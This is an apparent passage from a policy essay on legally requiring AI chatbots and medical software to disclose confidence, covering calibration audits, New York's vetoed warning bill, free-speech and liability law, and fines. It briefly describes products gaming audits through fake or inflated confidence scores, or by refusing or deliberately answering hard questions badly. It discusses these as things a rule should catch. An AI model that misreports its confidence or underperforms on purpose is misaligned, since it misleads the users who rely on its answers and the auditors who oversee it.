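| Duty to withhold low-confidence answers | The same, plus lost answers and a way to pass cases on | Stops people acting on those answers, including the right ones | Error rate of the answers shown, share withheld, and what users got instead |

The cost rises most after the first row because any company can add a line of text, but the other options all need a score that works and graded answers to prove it. Published calibration results would help a hospital compare two products, but the woman with eleven drugs is unlikely to read them. She might not see a score offered on request either, since Warren and colleagues found that few people ask chatbots for one.

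A rule on low-confidence warnings has to specify when they must appear. If companies choose their own thresholds, they can set them so low that the warning never appears. A single legal threshold for every product will miss cases like the 15% chance of melanoma. The law could instead set a target for the result, such as requiring warnings on at least 70% of a product's wrong answers but on no more than half of all its answers. Product A would pass, because the answers it marks 60% make up half of its answers and include 80% of its errors, but Product B would fail.

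### Wording that a fake score would fail

A law that said only "the product must display its confidence" would let product B print 75% on everything. A rule for software that recommends drug doses could instead read:

> With each recommended dose, the provider must show the user its estimated probability that the dose is right for the patient described. In an independent test on representative questions, the average estimate in each band must not differ from actual accuracy by clearly more than 5 percentage points. In the same test, the estimates must have a clearly lower Brier score than the product would get by showing its overall accuracy on every answer. The provider must publish the product's accuracy and the share of questions it declines to answer.

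Product B meets the second paragraph but fails the third, because it always shows the same score, which is the constant it has to beat. The product that randomly shows 70% or 80% fails too. The fourth paragraph would expose a company that improved its results by refusing difficult questions or deliberately answering them badly. The word "clearly" allows for chance variation, and a regulator would have to define it with a statistical test. Measuring accuracy to within 5 points takes about 138 graded answers for a band where the product shows 90% confidence, and 369 where it shows 60%.

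### What lawmakers have proposed

New York came close to enacting the weakest option. In March 2026 its legislature passed bill A3411-B, which would have required generative AI systems to display a notice that their outputs "may be inaccurate". Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November, objecting to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would also cover artistic work not meant to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Clyde Vanel, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes to agree on a compromise next year.

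Legislators had already weakened the bill before it reached the governor. The first version, still on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) page, required a warning designed to "consistently apprise the user" that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that legislators removed "consistently" and "inappropriate" and cut the fine from $25,000 to $1,000. The sponsors introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. The notice would not have helped readers tell those allegations from true statements.

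In the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026), chief data officer of Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), called on providers of general-purpose AI to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA set no deadline and considers such chatbots outside its remit. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that an FCA official said the regulator would not advocate legislation.

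The FCA's request followed *The Mills Review* (2026), which its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills. He recommended that the FCA examine within three to six months how people use general-purpose chatbots for their finances. About 26% of UK adults in his research trusted these tools for financial advice. In an FCA survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose tool gave them investment advice. A fixed notice is well suited to correcting that mistake, because the lack of redress applies to every answer.

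Other proposals concern the status of the product or the safety of its users:

- Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a children's advocacy group, would require a notice that the chatbot is not human and ban chatbots from claiming to give qualified medical or legal advice.
- The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would tell people which of their personal characteristics most influenced a decision about them, such as a loan refusal.
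- The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends six principles for chatbot laws, including transparency and a review of each law's effects after it passes.

None of these bills and reports would require a confidence score on each output. No other known proposal would either, though one could easily go unnoticed among the nearly 100 chatbot bills that the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts in US states this year. EASA's guidance for aviation remains the closest official text.

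### The case for a mandate

Bhatt and colleagues argued in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2021) that telling people how uncertain a prediction is should count as transparency, alongside explaining how the model works. They thought it could help people find unfairness, make better decisions and trust a system to the right degree. For example, a skin cancer program trained on few photographs of dark skin should be less certain about dark-skinned patients. A confidence score could reveal that to the doctor and the patient, while an average accuracy figure would hide it. But the score may also be wrong for those patients, so this argument depends on auditing the scores separately for each group.

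The strongest economic argument for a requirement is that a company that discloses its product's uncertainty while its rivals don't may lose customers, since people in the experiments found confident advice more useful. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. A hospital can demand confidence scores in its contract, but a person using a chatbot at home doesn't have that bargaining power.

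The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official sources and found behaviour consistent with this argument. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026) reports that the chatbots rarely admitted not knowing and tried to answer every query. According to the institute's own page, one told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Any sign of doubt would have been useful to someone about to apply. Several of the models were small or already dated, and the study doesn't show that commercial pressure caused the problem.

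A mandate could also work without changing what users do. From 2006 the FDA required food labels to state the amount of trans fat, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. By 2009, trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults were 58% lower than in 2000, though local bans and publicity also contributed. AI companies that had to publish their calibration might likewise improve it, even if most users ignored the scores.

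### The case against

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure rarely achieve their aims. Disclosure works only if the lawmaker asks for the right information, the company supplies it clearly, and the reader notices it, understands it and uses it well. If each of those five steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, disclosure would work about 17% of the time. They also argued that disclosure tempts lawmakers because it costs governments little and seems to do something, which can delay better rules. For example, a legislature could require chatbots to show a confidence score when they recommend drug doses, and then feel no need to ask whether they should recommend doses at all.

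Supporters can reply that most of the failures in that work involve long documents, such as mortgage papers and privacy policies, while a score is short and appears at the moment of decision. But short disclosures can fail too. Daniel Ho found in 2012 that nearly all restaurants in San Diego had an A for hygiene, which made the grade about as informative as product B's 75%. That is a good reason to test discrimination, as the draft rule above does, but testing doesn't help if people misread an informative score.

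Another objection is that users ignore warnings they see too often. CCIA, a technology trade association, raised this with Governor Hochul in its *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026), citing cookie notices and nurses' equipment alarms. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues supports the concern, finding that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often right. The objection is stronger against a general notice or a score on every output than against a warning that appears only on doubtful answers.

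CCIA's letter is less persuasive on the wording, because CCIA criticised "consistently" and "inappropriate" in August, five months after the legislature passed a version without either word. CCIA did raise the practical problem that a voice-only product has nowhere to display anything.

Finally, a number can look more exact than it is. A figure like "83.7% confident" implies that the product was measured to a tenth of a percentage point, but a typical audit measures a confidence band only to within 3 to 10 points. A regulator could ban figures more precise than the audit supports, so the product would show "about 85%" or "8 in 10". Rounding doesn't fix the more serious false precision that arises when the audit covered different questions from the one the user is asking.

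### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits what US governments can make companies say. The most lenient test for such requirements comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. Under the test, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

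In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The test did not apply because the notice did not concern the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. The Court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

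A notice that a chatbot's answers may be inaccurate is factual and hard to dispute. CCIA overstates the law when it claims that courts allow compelled warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", since *Zauderer* involved no science. Hochul's objection is stronger. The lenient test is for commercial speech, which is mainly speech that proposes a transaction, and a short story or an answer about politics may not qualify even if the user pays for the chatbot. In its *Letter of Opposition to New York A3411-A*, NetChoice, another trade association, similarly links its First Amendment concerns to the bill's broad definition of AI.

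A court might also have to decide whether a confidence score is a fact or an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, partly because it forced them to express views on contested subjects. A state that required a chatbot to rate its own answer on a political dispute could face the same objection. The requirement would be easier to defend in court if the state defined the score by its measured accuracy (for example, the share of doses marked 85% that pharmacists judged correct) and limited it to questions with checkable answers.

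Courts have ruled both ways on recent disclosure laws. A federal district court upheld a New York law requiring shops to tell customers, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." That ruling was on appeal in March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), another court blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-generated election content, partly because the required label could have filled a parody video's whole screen. Neither case involved a confidence score, but they suggest that requiring a short factual statement about a sale is legally much safer than requiring a large label on political speech. Requiring a general chatbot to withhold answers would be even harder to defend, because it suppresses speech instead of adding to it.

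### Who is liable for an answer marked 60%

Suppose the woman takes a wrong dose marked 60% and ends up in hospital. In the United States, makers can be liable for failing to warn about a product's dangers, and a low score is a warning. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot could be wrong. A low score on the answer itself would probably help the maker more than such a general warning.

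Showing a low confidence score wouldn't shift all the liability to the user. Under widely used principles of US product law, a warning generally does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have sold a safer design. If a dose the product suggested harmed her, her lawyer could argue that the company knew it had a 40% chance of being wrong and should have withheld it. A high score on a wrong dose would also hurt the company, because it would have encouraged her to rely on the answer. Companies might respond by giving every answer a low score, but an audit could detect that the scores were miscalibrated.

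In products for professionals such as doctors, a displayed score can move some of the legal risk to the user. US courts often hold that the maker of a prescription drug or medical device has met its duty to warn if it warned the doctor properly. A doctor who followed advice marked 60% would then have to explain why, and a doctor who rejected correct advice marked 95% might have to as well. Doctors could start following the score to protect themselves, even when they have good reasons to disagree.

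The EU's new product liability directive covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It bars makers from excluding their liability by contract, but courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Ignoring a clear low-confidence warning might count as fault.

A mandate should therefore specify how the display affects liability. Hawaii's bill usefully provides that compliance "shall not be a defense" to breaking other laws. But the bill would also let a developer escape joint liability with a deployer for certain misuse if the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse and had specifically disallowed it in its disclosures. A developer might try to disallow any reliance on scores below 70% and keep selling the product to people who predictably rely on them. Vanel has sponsored a separate New York bill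 on liability for incorrect chatbot information, which PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information* lists as still in committee.

### Auditors, new audits and fines

A company can test its own scores cheaply, but it has an interest in the result, and hiring an outside auditor may not solve this. In a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared auditors whom the plants chose and paid with auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this by collecting a fee from companies, assigning the auditors and having a second team regrade some answers.

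Lawmakers are already considering independent audits of chatbots for other purposes. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two California bills that would require such audits of companion chatbots for child safety, and each had passed one chamber by August. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that a national commission in Britain recommended a staged rollout of medical AI, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the medicines regulator.

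A single audit before launch is not enough, because accuracy changes. Reasonable triggers for a new test include:

- a new model, or a new method of calculating the score
- a new group of users or type of question
- a local check that finds accuracy well below the stated confidence
- serious harm after a high-confidence answer
- a year without a test

If every update to a chatbot required a full audit, the provider might put off updates that fix errors. Regulators could first require a small test of about 35 answers in the highest confidence band, then a full audit only if the test found a large gap between confidence and accuracy. The FDA has a similar process for medical devices. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a plan for future changes to a device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application.

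Fines should distinguish between a missing display, an inaccurate score and a dishonest one. New York's bill counted every user who didn't get the notice as a separate violation. A company whose chatbot had a million users in the state could have owed $1 billion for leaving out one line of text. The bill also appeared to cover internal tools, so a firm that gave one to 300 employees could have owed $300,000. For an inaccurate score, an order to correct or remove it within a month would usually make more sense than an immediate fine, because an honest company can also miss the accuracy target.

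The fine for inflating confidence scores has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If inflated scores earn a company $2 million and inspectors catch one such company in four, the fine has to exceed $8 million. Companies would also have to keep records of the scores they showed and the product version that produced them, because inspectors would need both to prove that scores were inflated.

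### A stroke detector and a chatbot

Some hospital software examines CT scans of the head for a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist, often before a radiologist has looked at the scan. The FDA authorised the first product of this kind, made by Viz.ai, in 2018. The six options would affect such a tool and a general chatbot quite differently:

| Requirement | Emergency stroke tool | General chatbot |
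|---|---|---|
| General notice | Adds nothing for a trained specialist | Cheap, and some chatbots already have one |
| Documented calibration | Lets the hospital check the tool against its own patients | Useful to researchers and competitors, rarely to users |
| Score on request | Too slow in an emergency | Possible, but few people would ask |
| Low-confidence warning | Works as a second level of alert | Suits health, money and legal questions |
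| Score on every output | Feasible, since every scan poses the same question | Makes no sense for a poem, and is ambiguous for a long reply |
| Duty to withhold | Dangerous unless the case goes straight to a person | Possible for narrow subjects such as drug doses |

Suppose a hospital runs the stroke software on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a blocked artery. The software raises 100 red alerts, of which 80 are real, and 145 amber ones, of which 15 are real. It misses the other five blockages. If regulators required it to withhold the low-confidence amber alerts, specialists would avoid 130 false alarms but would not be alerted to 15 strokes. Checking an alert takes a specialist a few minutes, while a stroke patient can lose the ability to speak or walk, so the hospital would surely want the amber alerts. A better rule would require two levels of alert and a deadline for checking alerts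 at each level.

A display on the alerts would not help the five patients whose blockages the software missed, so the radiologist still has to read every scan. The software should also report any scan it could not analyse. An inspector could test all of this in an afternoon with a few hundred stored scans whose diagnoses are known, including some that are blurred or incomplete.

A chatbot has no such fixed task, so a rule would have to name the subjects it covers. For drug doses, a regulator could choose between a notice on every answer and a warning on the doubtful ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask product A about a dose, and one in 20 of those who see a notice calls a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time. A notice on every answer would lead to 50 calls and prevent about 10 wrong doses:

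$$50\times(0.95-0.75)=10$$

A warning only on the answers marked 60% would lead to 25 calls and prevent nearly as many:

$$25\times(0.95-0.60)=8.75$$

The selective warning prevents more wrong doses than the notice if about 6% of people respond to the warning instead of 5%. That seems likely if people pay more attention to a warning they see less often, but nobody has measured this on a real chatbot.

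The chatbot would also have to recognise a question about a dose. An inspector could test this by sending a few hundred questions in ordinary language, such as "can I take half my heart pill now my kidneys are bad?", mixed with harmless ones about recipes and houseplants. The results would show how often the warning fails to appear when it should and how often it appears when it shouldn't. A narrow rule would also be easier for voice-only products to follow, since the chatbot could say "I'm not sure about this dose, so please ask a pharmacist first" and leave its other answers unchanged.
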